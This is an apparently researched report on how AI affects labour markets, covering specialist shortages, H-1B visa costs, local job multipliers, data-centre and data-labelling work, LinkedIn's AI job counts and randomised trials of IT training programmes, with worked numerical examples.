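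A low unemployment rate among computing graduates would not show that AI employers want them, because a graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. There can also be a shortage of experienced specialists when graduate unemployment is high. For example, a city might have 300 unfilled AI jobs, 250 of which require five years' experience, and 200 new graduates looking for AI work. The graduates could fill only 50 of the jobs, leaving 150 graduates without an AI job and 250 jobs without a suitable applicant. More university places would increase the number of graduates without an AI job, and would not help fill the 250 jobs until at least five years after the extra students graduated.

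### Visa rules

Immigration rules can exclude specialists whom employers already want to hire, a difficulty that some British AI employers reported.

American employers use the H-1B visa to sponsor foreigners for technical jobs. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. If a worker stays for three years, the fee would add about $33,000 a year to the cost of employing them. That is 26% of the salary of a data engineer on $130,000, but only 3% for a researcher on $1 million. The fee would therefore deter employers from hiring ordinary engineers and beginners much more than from hiring star researchers.

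The administration also proposed limiting how long foreign students can stay. Interface warns that this would end their current option to work for up to 36 months after their studies. Non-residents receive 67% of American master's degrees in AI software-related subjects. If half of them had to leave, American employers would lose about a third of these master's graduates each year. Interface reports that in one year, arrivals fell by 46% among Indian students and 26% among Chinese students.

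Interface's workforce data end in September 2025, too early to measure the fee's effect. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of AI professionals in the United States who had trained in China fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, while the share trained in India rose from 15.6% to 19.0%, so the combined share hardly changed. Interface also found that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way, but Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 the United States still gained more AI specialists from abroad than it lost.

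European policy on foreign workers varies. France issued 15.9% fewer long-term visas to salaried workers in 2025, according to provisional figures. But in January 2026 the EU and India agreed a trade deal with a separate framework that would let Indian professionals work in the EU in 17 kinds of services, including IT.

Arrow's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much such restrictions could worsen a shortage. In the example city, each extra $1,000 of pay attracts five more specialists, and the shortage settles at 300. If three of those five would have come from abroad and can no longer get visas, the shortage settles at 375, even though demand is growing no faster.

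## Studies of firms and cities: whether other workers gain when AI specialists are hired

Hiring AI specialists also affects other workers. A bank that hires ten specialists may launch new services and need more call-centre staff, or it may need fewer fraud investigators. The specialists also spend their pay on meals, haircuts and building work, which creates jobs outside AI. Studies find that firms hiring AI workers grow, but also shift towards more educated staff. Studies of cities mostly suggest that each new high-tech job creates roughly one other local job, far fewer than the five often quoted.

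### Firms that hired AI workers

In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured how many AI workers American listed companies employed. They used 180 million job advertisements to find which skills tend to appear alongside machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing. They then searched 535 million career histories for the most closely related skills.

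Between 2010 and 2018, companies whose share of AI workers rose by one standard deviation more than at other companies increased their employment by an extra 18.1% and their sales by 19.5%, so sales per worker hardly changed. These companies also registered more trademarks and product patents, so they seem to have grown by selling new products rather than by making the old ones with fewer people. Large companies gained the most.

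Growing companies can also afford more AI staff, so growth might have caused the hiring. Babina and colleagues found no unusual growth before companies invested in AI, and the gains appeared two to three years afterwards. They also looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research. When commercial interest in AI rose sharply after 2012, those companies could hire AI graduates more easily, and they grew faster too. This test only works if other companies had trouble hiring such graduates, so its results are also some evidence that AI specialists were scarce in those years.

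Workers without degrees may not gain when a company's total employment grows. The same researchers found in *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (2022) that the share of staff with degrees rose at companies investing in AI. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 300 of them graduates, and its workforce grows by 18.1%. If the share of graduates rises to 40%, it employs 709 non-graduates, nine more than before, but if the share rises to 45%, it employs 650, which is 50 fewer than before.

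### Workplaces where AI could take over tasks

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used the same supplier's job advertisements for 2010 to 2018 but found that other hiring fell. They used the occupations that about a million American workplaces advertised in 2010–12 to estimate how much of each workplace's work AI could do, rather than starting from who hired AI workers. They left out information and business services because companies in those sectors mainly supply AI to others.

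Acemoglu and colleagues compared workplaces one standard deviation apart in exposure to AI, roughly the difference between finance and mining. The more exposed workplaces advertised 15% more AI jobs and about 14% fewer other jobs. Among workplaces in the same firm, the fall in advertisements for other jobs was only about 5%. The implied fall in employment was 7.2%, with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points, so it could be zero. The results also depend on how one measures exposure, since one of the three measures showed no consistent link with hiring. The researchers found no effect on total employment in the more exposed industries or occupations.

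Their model shows when AI would reduce other hiring:

change in other staff = exposure × (−1 + (d × p − 1) × s)

Exposure is the share of the work that AI takes over, and s is how much cheaper AI does it. p is the share of any cost saving that the employer passes on to customers, and d is the percentage by which sales rise when prices fall by 1%. Suppose AI takes over 10% of a bank's work at a saving of 30%, the bank passes on the whole saving, and d is 2. The bank then needs 7% fewer other staff. Customers would have to respond very strongly to price, with d at least 4.3, to avoid any reduction.

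The model leaves out new products, which Babina and colleagues consider the main source of growth. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, reconciles conflicting studies by suggesting that demand for AI skills can grow while other jobs disappear. That cannot fully explain the findings here, because total employment grew at the companies that hired AI workers.

A better explanation is that the two studies measure different things. In Acemoglu and colleagues' data, exposure accounts for only 1.6% of the variation in AI hiring between workplaces. A simple comparison in the same data shows AI hiring and other hiring rising together, as in the study of listed companies. So employers who hired AI workers were usually expanding, but those who adopted AI because it could do their staff's tasks hired fewer other people. Acemoglu and colleagues roughly estimate that this kind of adoption reduced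 other hiring in finance by about 1% over the period.

### Firms since generative AI

Both of those studies end in 2018, before ChatGPT. The closest update is Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, in which junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell about 9% behind that at other firms. Babina and colleagues found that, in the earlier period, companies investing in AI increased their share of junior staff and had proportionally fewer middle managers and senior staff. Generative AI may have reversed that pattern, though the two studies define adoption and seniority differently.

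*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that companies that adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot hired fewer technical staff, mainly because they hired fewer juniors for jobs that involve a lot of coding. They placed fewer technical advertisements, but each stayed up for as long as before, which suggests that the companies wanted fewer people rather than that they struggled to find them. The study relies on the timing of scheduled contract reviews, which had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot existed, or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals afterwards. The result conflicts with the study Meng and Chen cite in which Copilot users hired more entry-level engineers.

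A study of nearly 22,000 firms by the financial services company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs was more encouraging. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the third of adopters that spent the most on AI tools had 10.2% more staff two years after adoption. Most of the growth was in entry-level jobs, including sales and customer service, which are open to many people without technical training.

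But these firms spent only $33 a month per employee on average. At that rate, a firm with 100 staff spends about $40,000 a year on AI and gains ten employees, who might cost $500,000. The software seems unlikely to have caused so much hiring. Many of the firms were growing fast and backed by venture capital, according to WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026), a summary from an accountants' association, so they would probably have hired anyway.

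*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no large-scale fall in staff numbers at the largest American companies up to 2025. But the kinds of workers firms hire can change even when total staff numbers do not. *Complement or substitute?* (2024) found that where AI jobs became more common, skills that complement AI appeared more often in advertisements for other jobs. In the United States, skills that AI can replace also appeared less often. Workers with skills that AI can replace could lose out even at a growing company.

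### The local job multiplier

Economists call a software company tradable because it sells to customers all over the world, and a hairdresser non-tradable because they sell only to people nearby. The software company's staff spend part of the money it earns near home. The local job multiplier is the number of other local jobs that appear for each new job in a given industry.

*Local Multipliers and Human Capital in the US and Sweden* (Moretti and Thulin, 2012) explains that the multiplier should be larger for well-paid jobs, because those workers have more to spend and spend more of it on personal services. The multiplier should be smaller where housing is scarce, because newcomers push up rents, employers then have to pay more, and some of them hire fewer people or leave.

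Enrico Moretti's estimates for American cities, based on censuses from 1980 to 2000, popularised the idea that new jobs in some industries create work for other people nearby. He found 1.6 extra local jobs for each new manufacturing job and 4.9 for each new high-tech job. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Multiplier Effect of Innovation Jobs* rounded the high-tech figure to five and listed waiters, hairdressers and carpenters among those who benefit.

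Moretti's estimates by education give little support to that list. Each new skilled job in a tradable industry added about two local jobs for people who had been to college and 0.3 for people who had not. The second figure has a standard error of 1.7, so the true number could be anywhere from three jobs lost to more than three gained.

Most later estimates are lower than Moretti's. Bartik and Sotherland (2019), in *Local Job Multipliers in the United States*, used more detailed industry data and put the high-tech multiplier at 1.9 to 2.0. This includes the original job, so they found about one extra job, compared with Moretti's 4.9, and nearly two in places that already had a large high-tech industry. Osman and Kemeny (2022), in *Local job multipliers revisited*, criticised earlier studies for using arbitrary periods and leaving out smaller places, and found less than one extra job. Van Dijk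 (2018), in *Robustness of econometrically estimated local multipliers across different methods and data*, found smaller multipliers than Moretti for tradable industries in general.

*Local High-Tech Job Multipliers in Europe* found up to five extra jobs in less-skilled services for each worker in a high-skilled occupation. What Works Growth's *Local multipliers* (2019), a British review of the evidence, gives an average of 1.9 extra jobs for each tech job. *Do low-skilled workers gain from high-tech employment growth?* (Lee and Clarke, 2019) estimated 0.7 for Britain.

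| Where | Source | Other local jobs per new high-tech job |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | *Local High-Tech Job Multipliers in Europe* | up to 5 (per high-skilled worker) |
| United States | Moretti, in Moretti and Thulin | 4.9 |
| Average of several studies | What Works Growth | 1.9 |
| Sweden | Moretti and Thulin | about 1 |
| United States | Bartik and Sotherland | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| United States | Osman and Kemeny | less than 1 |
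| Britain | Lee and Clarke | 0.7 |

### More jobs and lower average pay in Britain

Lee and Clarke come closest to measuring what happens to workers without much education. They compared 182 local labour markets in Britain between 2009 and 2015, and defined low-skilled workers as the third of adults with the fewest qualifications. For every ten new jobs in high-tech and digital industries, about seven appeared in local services and construction, and six of those went to low-skilled workers.

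But where high-tech employment grew by 10%, average hourly pay for low-skilled workers was about 1.6% lower than it would otherwise have been, or 1.7% lower after allowing for local housing costs. Workers in the middle third gained about 2%.

Lee and Clarke attribute the fall to people entering work in poorly paid jobs. If 100 people earn £10 an hour and ten more start at £8, the average drops to £9.82, although nobody's pay has been cut. They found no loss of low-skilled jobs in tradable industries such as manufacturing, so high-tech growth does not seem to have pushed people out of better jobs. If this interpretation is right, low-skilled workers gain overall.

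The paper's figures suggest that new entrants explain only part of the fall. High-tech and digital industries employ about 7% of workers, so in a town with 100,000 jobs, 10% growth in high-tech jobs means 700 more of them and about 420 more low-skilled jobs. If low-skilled workers already held 30,000 jobs, the new entrants would make up 1.4% of the group. Even if they earned a fifth less than the rest of the group, they would lower average pay by only 0.3%. So either people already in work also lost out, or the true fall is smaller than the estimated 1.6%. The second explanation is possible because the estimate's 95% range runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

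### A thousand specialists and one service worker's rent

The table shows a hypothetical city that gains 1,000 AI specialists, all from elsewhere. It uses Moretti's multiplier and the British one, and all the other figures are invented. It assumes that half of the other new jobs go to people who move to the city, that service pay rises by 0.5% for every 700 extra local jobs, and that rents rise by 1% for every 675 people who arrive. The last three rows concern a waiter who already had a job, earns $30,000 a year and pays $12,000 in rent.

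| | Multiplier of 4.9 | Multiplier of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Other local jobs | 4,900 | 700 |
| Jobs for existing residents | 2,450 | 350 |
| People moving to the city | 3,450 | 1,350 |
| Waiter's extra pay | $1,050 | $150 |
| Waiter's extra rent | $613 | $240 |
| Waiter's gain or loss | +$437 | −$90 |

With the low multiplier, the waiter is worse off because the 1,000 specialists need homes even if they create few other jobs. If the city built enough housing to halve the rise in rents, the waiter would gain $30 instead. A resident who was out of work and gets one of the new jobs does much better than the waiter in either case, and a waiter who owns a home doesn't pay the higher rent.

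Rents may matter less in most places than in San Francisco. Adjusting for housing costs made little difference to the British results, and Lee and Clarke report that Kemeny and Osman found much the same in American cities. But these results are averages, and AI specialists mostly gather in places like London, where living costs including housing rose by 3.3% a year between 2009 and 2015, compared with 2.1% in Durham.

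### Whether the specialists caused the growth

Cities that are growing for other reasons attract both AI specialists and restaurants. If a new airport brought both, for example, a simple comparison of cities would wrongly attribute the restaurant jobs to the specialists.

To reduce this problem, most of these studies predict each city's high-tech growth from its starting mix of industries and national trends. If 5% of a city's jobs are in software and software employment grows by 20% elsewhere in the country, the predicted growth equals 1% of the city's jobs, regardless of what else happens in that city. Researchers then test whether cities with higher predicted growth gained more service jobs. The method can still mislead if cities that started with many software jobs had other advantages, such as a good university.

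Lee and Clarke therefore also tried a second predictor, the location of art and design schools founded before the First World War, which may have left a tradition of technical skill. This gave a multiplier of about 1.8, which they treat as an upper limit. The usual method gave 0.7, and the estimate with no correction was 0.4. Because this range is so wide, the British figure is a rough guide at best.

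New local jobs may also replace jobs in other places. If a restaurant opens in Manchester because its customers moved there from Leeds, Manchester gains jobs but the country may not. Moretti and Thulin therefore treat the local multiplier for services as an upper limit on the national one.

None of these studies measures AI jobs, and high-tech jobs are an imperfect substitute. Moretti's high-tech industries made computers, electrical machinery and professional equipment. Lee and Clarke include oil and gas pipelines as well as software, and found a multiplier of 0.6 for digital industries, which is smaller and less certain than the 1.2 they found for other high-tech industries. AI specialists earn more than most of these workers, which should raise the multiplier. They also cluster in places such as California, where a high-tech job may bring more local jobs but housing is scarce. Oxford Economics'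 *AI is driving divergent growth trends across US metros* reports that output in New York, San Francisco and Seattle has grown strongly while job gains have lagged, which does not suggest a large multiplier.

### Access to AI jobs and tools

Workers can share in the gains indirectly, through jobs in local services, data-centre construction or data labelling, or directly, by getting an AI-related job or using AI at work. In *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, written for the OECD, Lane (2024) concluded that the main risk for workers without degrees is poor access to AI-related jobs and to the use of AI at work. Men with degrees are overrepresented among both AI specialists and people who use AI at work.

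Workers with degrees face more disruption because AI can do more of the tasks in office and professional jobs than in jobs such as cleaning and food preparation. But up to 2022 this exposure had not hurt them on the whole. Employment grew faster between 2012 and 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Those figures predate most use of generative AI, and the later fall in junior hiring shows that exposure can also do harm.

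Lane suggests aiming AI training at women, older workers and people without degrees. Such training would help a waiter only if it were useful in the job or led to a different one.

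## Data-centre and data-labelling work: AI-related jobs that need no computing degree

AI spending also directly creates jobs that do not require a computing degree. Electricians and pipefitters build data centres, a much smaller number of technicians keep them running, and data labellers prepare and grade the examples that models learn from. These jobs differ greatly in pay and in how long they last.

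### Electricians and other construction trades

American job advertisements that mention data centres more than doubled in the two years to June 2026, while advertisements overall fell by about 12%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Those mentioning data centres still make up only six in every 1,000. The count includes any advertisement containing "data center", so it picks up some unrelated jobs and misses some relevant ones. Revelio Labs' *Data Centers are Spreading the AI Boom Beyond Tech Hubs* (2026) reports that demand for construction workers on data-centre projects has grown by more than 430% since ChatGPT's launch.

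Contractors say they cannot find enough people. The Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that 81% of firms with openings for electricians had difficulty filling them. The figure for concrete workers was 76%, so the shortage, if there is one, isn't specific to the trades that data centres need most. Among firms with openings for hourly workers, 88% found them "as hard or harder" to fill than a year earlier, but only 50% found them harder. More firms had cut their staff by at least 5% over the year (37%) than had expanded by that much (34%).

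Even so, many contractors are competing for workers on pay. Fifty-five per cent had raised hourly workers' base pay by more than the year before, whereas only 19% of employers in ManpowerGroup's worldwide survey said they were raising wages at all. Among contractors reporting on the effects of data-centre projects, 58% said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers and 49% said the projects had pushed up wages.

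Green (2026), in *The profession AI is hitting the hardest*, quotes the association's director of market insights, who argues that higher pay only moves the same electricians from one employer to another. This is largely right in the short run, because an electrical apprenticeship takes several years, so the response of supply to pay in Arrow's formula is close to zero. Higher pay still determines which buildings go up. A data-centre builder can end its own shortage by outbidding a housebuilder, but the housebuilder is then short of electricians. Over several years, better pay should also attract apprentices and persuade some older electricians to retire later.

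Forecasts of the gap differ widely. Fore (2026), in *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*, cites an estimate that 2.1 million skilled-trade jobs could go unfilled by 2030, but that figure covers the whole economy, so it is of little use for estimating the gap in data-centre work. *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, a study of the AI building boom by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the need at 140,000 electricians, pipefitters, welders and other workers.

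The Google manager in Fore's article describes the open jobs as "just waiting to be filled", and gives master electrician and lead pipefitter as examples. Neither job requires a four-year degree, but becoming a master electrician normally takes years of supervised work and, in most American states, a licence. A licence requirement also limits the pool of candidates more rigidly than a degree requirement, because employers cannot legally waive it as they can a degree. Half of the contractors said available candidates lacked the necessary skills, certificates or licences, and 36% mentioned candidates without a driving licence, work permit or clean background check.

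People who qualify can earn well. *Construction workers are earning up to 30% more* (Paoli, 2025) reports that some data-centre construction workers earn six-figure salaries. Fortune (2026) puts the maximum for a senior electrician at about $110,000, and quotes a claim of up to $300,000 for electricians who know liquid cooling and fibre cabling. The $300,000 figure presumably applies to very few people.

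Advertised pay for ordinary workers gives a better idea of the data-centre pay premium. Indeed Hiring Lab found that hourly jobs in installation and maintenance, the group that fits the cables, computers and electrical equipment, paid $10 more at data centres. That is a premium of 42%, which implies roughly $34 an hour instead of $24. Among jobs that advertised an annual salary, the premium was only 12%. Both comparisons cover a whole occupational group, so part of the gap could arise because data centres hire more electrical technicians and fewer general handymen.

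### One project, from construction to operation

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle is developing for OpenAI, shows how few of these jobs remain once a data centre opens. In *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026), Oracle representatives said the project had created 9,000 construction jobs and would create 1,000 long-term ones. Other estimates vary widely. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57 jobs, with about 100 expected from the first phase. A fact sheet from Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700, including jobs at a nearby expansion, while Construction Owners' *Stargate AI data center nears completion in Abilene* gives about 300.

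| Source | Construction workers | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor Perspectives | not given | at least 57 |
| Construction Owners | about 6,000 | about 300 |
| Hunt and colleagues | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Oracle | over 6,400 a day | nearly 1,700, with expansion |

The figures for permanent jobs are promises or forecasts, and developers have an interest in making them large. Oracle's figures of 9,000 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones would mean about one permanent job for every nine in construction.

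However, permanent jobs can eventually provide as much work as construction. Construction began in 2024 and should finish in 2027. If an average of 6,000 people worked on the site for those three years, they would do 18,000 person-years of work. A permanent staff of 1,000 would take 18 years to do the same amount, while a staff of 300 would take 60 years.

Electricians may find other work when a project ends, because hospitals and factories need wiring too, but they may have to move. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 26% of data-centre job advertisements specified up to 50% travel, compared with fewer than 1% of others. Workers who follow the projects also risk losing a job far from home. A case manager at an Abilene homeless shelter told Hunt and colleagues that he gets calls from people who came to work at the data centre, were fired, and are now stuck.

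High local rents can also absorb much of the higher pay. The average rent in Abilene has risen nearly 50% in a year to almost $2,600 a month, an increase of about $10,400 a year. That is half of the $20,800 a year, before tax, that a full-time worker would gain from an extra $10 an hour. One energy construction worker said his family was earning more than ever but had nothing left to save. The head of the city's development corporation pointed to full shops and new tax revenue, though several businesses in the centre told the reporters they had seen no extra trade.

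Meta's campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, follows a similar pattern. In *One Year In* (2025), Meta expected a peak of 5,000 construction workers and more than 500 operational jobs. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives updated figures of 7,500 construction workers and 1,000 operational jobs after an expansion. An investment of $50 billion works out at $50 million per permanent job. KPEL, a local radio station, reports that Meta expects to reach 1,000 permanent jobs only by 2036, so some residents may wait a decade for one.

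### Data-centre technicians

Data-centre technicians replace failed parts, trace faulty connections and monitor the machines day and night. A single site needs few of them. Cleared4Takeoff's *Data Centers and Workforce Readiness* cites a Lightcast estimate of 50 to 400 permanent staff of all kinds, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 construction workers. Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centres, according to a 2024 company report cited by Advisor Perspectives. But employment in American data centres grew by more than 60% between 2016 and 2023, according to official data in *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (Foote and Wilkie-Rogers, 2025). Men held far more of the jobs than women. In Virginia, the gap widened to 30 percentage points in 2018, when about 65% of workers were men and 35% were women.

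On paper, data-centre technician jobs require little education. Built In's *How to Land a Six-Figure Data Center Job* says that they typically require a high school diploma and pay $60,000 to $90,000 a year, and that employers such as Equinix train people on the job. A certificate or experience in technical support helps, but technicians do not need an electrician's licence to replace a server.

Actual hiring looks less open than job advertisements suggest. Universities were the largest source of new data-centre staff, at 50%, in a survey by the Uptime Institute (2025), which advises and certifies data-centre operators. That figure covers engineers and managers as well as technicians. Indeed Hiring Lab found that many applicants already worked as network engineers or data-centre technicians and that few came from unrelated fields, though some were security officers and forklift operators.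 As with firms that drop degree requirements, employers that ask only for a diploma may not actually hire people whose highest qualification is a diploma.

More than half of data-centre operators struggled to find qualified candidates in 2026, up from 46% the year before, and 28% had lost staff to competitors, according to Dubie's account of the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026). Electrical specialists and junior operations staff were the hardest to find. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported in December 2026 that half of technician jobs had been advertised for over a month. Slow hiring alone could explain this, though, since a month is not very long.

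Many of the vacancies may come from turnover. The Uptime Institute's *Staffing Survey 2025* (2025) found that junior facilities staff were in the shortest supply and also left most often. If ten operators each lose a technician to another of the ten, each has a vacancy to fill, but the industry has as many technicians as before. In that case, training more people would help less than giving current staff a reason to stay.

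The hours are one likely reason for leaving. Indeed Hiring Lab found that advertisements for IT support staff at data centres mentioned night work nearly 40 times as often as those for similar jobs elsewhere. Some of the extra pay therefore probably compensates for unpleasant shifts and would persist without a shortage. Data-centre employers also offer better benefits. Ninety per cent of their advertisements for installation and maintenance jobs mentioned an employer retirement plan, compared with 48% elsewhere. But they did not rely on signing bonuses, as one would expect them to if they were desperate to fill jobs quickly.

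A technician's job should be more secure than a construction worker's, since the machines need attention for as long as the site operates. Only about two in every 1,000 data-centre job advertisements describe the job as temporary, compared with ten in 1,000 other advertisements. This is poor evidence of security, however, because Indeed Hiring Lab points out that local tax deals often require a set number of permanent jobs, which gives employers a reason to describe jobs as permanent. Technicians can also move up into management. Facilities managers at data centres earn about $50,000, or 63%, more than those elsewhere, though a site with 100 staff needs very few of them.

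### Labelling data

People can label data almost anywhere with an internet connection, so wages in poorer countries influence what the work pays. Some labellers draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs to train software for driverless cars. Others compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. Developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well on that model.

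Some labellers are employees of outsourcing companies. Many others are self-employed contractors who find tasks through websites after passing a test. The websites pay by the task or the hour and can stop offering work without notice.

Perrigo (2023), in Time magazine's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that people in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI in 2021 and 2022 took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that its fee also covered managers, premises and benefits. Sama ended the contract months early because of the material involved. Some labellers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs.

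Pay is higher in the United States but still low by local standards. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 American data workers by a trade union and the campaign group TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Someone working those hours at that rate would earn $22,620 a year. If that person also spent five unpaid hours a week waiting for tasks, their effective pay would fall to $12.79 an hour. The sample is small, and dissatisfied workers may be more likely to answer a union's survey.

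### Lawyers and doctors who grade answers

As chatbots improve, fewer people can spot their mistakes. Almost anyone can spot a misspelled word, but it takes a doctor to notice that a chatbot has recommended two drugs that interact dangerously. AI companies therefore hire doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write difficult questions and list what a correct answer must contain. Developers can then score a model's answers against the list and use the scores to train the model.

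In September 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, dismissed about 500 data labellers, roughly a third of the team, and said it would cut back on generalists and expand its team of specialists tenfold, Business Insider reported.

Experts earn far more per hour. Mercor, an American company that recruits them, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average, nearly six times the median in the survey of American data workers. It also said it paid its more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, which is about $50 each, or 35 minutes' work at the average rate. Many were probably between projects or grading answers in the evenings after another job. The work can usefully supplement a practising lawyer's income, but few lawyers could give up their jobs for it.

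A lawyer with no technical training counts as a worker without a computing degree, but is hardly who policymakers have in mind when they promise AI jobs for everyone. General labellers cannot easily move up to expert grading, because its higher pay depends on a medical or legal qualification that they cannot gain through labelling.

### LinkedIn's 1.3 million new jobs

LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (January 2026) said that AI had created 1.3 million jobs worldwide between 2023 and 2025. The figure includes data annotators (another name for labellers), AI engineers, heads of AI, forward-deployed engineers and "AI forensic analysts", who check that AI systems remain accountable. LinkedIn sells recruitment services and online courses, so it benefits when people believe that AI creates jobs for those with the right skills.

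The report's chart gives five numbers, of which the largest is 774,000. Since LinkedIn says that data annotators account for most of the growth, that number must be theirs:

774,000 ÷ 1,307,000 ≈ 59%

The chart nevertheless describes all 1.3 million as "highly skilled jobs". In *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, LinkedIn's chief operating officer, Shapero, names AI engineers first and data annotators last.

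It is also unclear how many of these jobs have been filled. LinkedIn's report calls them "job opportunities" at one point. A news report quoted by Human Progress says that LinkedIn based its American figure of 640,000, nearly half the world total, on job advertisements. If the world figure is also based on advertisements, it has the same problems as other advertisement counts, such as including vacancies that nobody filled.

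It is also unclear whether the 1.3 million figure includes data-centre technicians. LinkedIn's announcement, as reproduced in Agile Brand Guide's *A New World of Work*, lists them as part of it. But the five numbers in the chart add up to 1.3 million without them, and Shapero counts more than 600,000 data-centre jobs separately.

LinkedIn doesn't say how many of the 1.3 million jobs need no degree. If the engineers, analysts and managers all need one, at most 774,000 jobs don't, and the number is lower because some annotators are expert graders with degrees. If a quarter of the annotators are such experts and the rest work half time, about 580,000 jobs need no degree, and they provide as much work as 290,000 full-time jobs.

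LinkedIn's separate figure of 600,000 data-centre jobs added in a single year probably includes more steady work for people without degrees. LinkedIn says the figure includes jobs off site, and most of the jobs cannot be inside new data centres, because employing 600,000 people at 400 per site would take 1,500 new sites. Among the ten most common roles, those that typically need no bachelor's degree made up 20% of data-centre hires and professional roles made up 21%. If the new jobs were divided the same way, at least 120,000 would need no degree. The true number could be more than twice that, because the other 59% of hires were in roles that LinkedIn does not list.

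## Training programmes: whether other routes into AI jobs work

Training could open better-paid technical jobs to people without the usual degree. The best evidence comes from randomised American trials of courses in IT support. Courses aimed at AI jobs mostly take people who already have a degree or can already program, and their published results lack a comparable control group.

### Per Scholas and Year Up

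Per Scholas, a non-profit that started in the Bronx, trains low-income adults for jobs such as help-desk technician. The course lasts 15 weeks and prepares people for an industry certificate in repairing computers and fixing network faults. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) covers two randomised trials at the Bronx site. (Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded the long-term follow-up of the second.)

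Applicants to the first trial needed a high school diploma and at least tenth-grade English and maths. In the second year, people offered a place earned $19,343 on average, 32% more than the control group.

The second trial randomly assigned 700 applicants between 2011 and 2013. Staff screened out people who seemed unlikely to finish and those who could easily have found a job without help. Nearly all of the 700 had a high school diploma, and 63% had some education beyond it.

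| Year after assignment | Average earnings, offered a place | Average earnings, control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | 14% |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | 15% |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | 6% |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | 5% |

The differences in years 9 and 10 are not statistically significant. The reported figures imply a 95% range for year 10 from about −$3,600 to +$7,600, so the gain may have disappeared or may be as large as in year 8. Over the decade, people offered a place earned about $42,000 more than the control group. The course cost roughly $8,000 per person in 2025 prices.

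These averages include the fifth of trainees who did not finish. If the course had no effect on their earnings, those who finished gained about $7,000 in year 8, rather than the $5,466 average. From year 5 onwards the two groups were equally likely to have a job, so the later gains came from better-paid work.

Year Up takes 18- to 24-year-olds with a high school diploma who are neither studying nor working full-time. They spend six months learning technical and office skills, mainly for computing and finance, then six months as interns at local firms. Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2026), which describes Year Up despite its title, reports a trial of 2,544 people in eight cities. In the seventh year, those offered a place earned $8,251 more than the control group, a 30% gain that showed no sign of shrinking. Year Up selects for motivation,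 so less motivated people might gain less.

In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) examined these and similar programmes, which train people for one industry and work closely with its employers. They suggest that the programmes succeed partly by teaching skills that many employers can use and verify, and partly by getting people with unusual backgrounds into well-paid industries.

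The same design does not work everywhere. Per Scholas's second trial was part of WorkAdvance, a project that included three other providers, which trained people for work such as manufacturing, transport and health care. According to CLEAR's *Employment and earnings effects WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*, a review for the US Department of Labor, none of the other three had a statistically significant effect on earnings in year seven.

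### From the help desk to machine learning

The trials show that employers will hire carefully selected people for computing jobs after a few months' training, and that the benefit can last for years. They do not show that a similar course could train someone to be a machine-learning engineer. The first Per Scholas course took about 500 hours, whereas England's machine-learning apprenticeship typically takes two years. Few trainees in the second trial can have become AI specialists, since they were earning about $45,000 after a decade.

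A support job could still be a first step if a technician later learns to program and moves into data engineering. The trials measured earnings but not occupations at that stage, so they don't show how often this happens. They also placed people in junior jobs before generative AI, and American firms that have since adopted it have cut back on junior hiring.

### What an 80% placement rate can hide

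AI courses usually publish a placement rate, the share of their graduates who found jobs. If a course admits 300 people, 100 drop out, and 160 of the remaining 200 find AI jobs, it can advertise a placement rate of 80%. But 65% of similar applicants turned away for lack of space might also find AI jobs.

The comparison suggesting that the course raised people's chances by 15 percentage points is unfair. The 80% leaves out everyone who dropped out, while the applicants turned away include people who would have dropped out if admitted. This is selection bias, which arises when the people counted differ from those they are compared with. A fair comparison includes all 300 entrants, so its result depends on what happened to the 100 who left.

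| Dropouts who find AI jobs | All entrants who find AI jobs | Share of entrants | Effect of the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 53% | −12 points |
| 35 | 195 | 65% | none |
| 50 | 210 | 70% | +5 points |
| 65 | 225 | 75% | +10 points |

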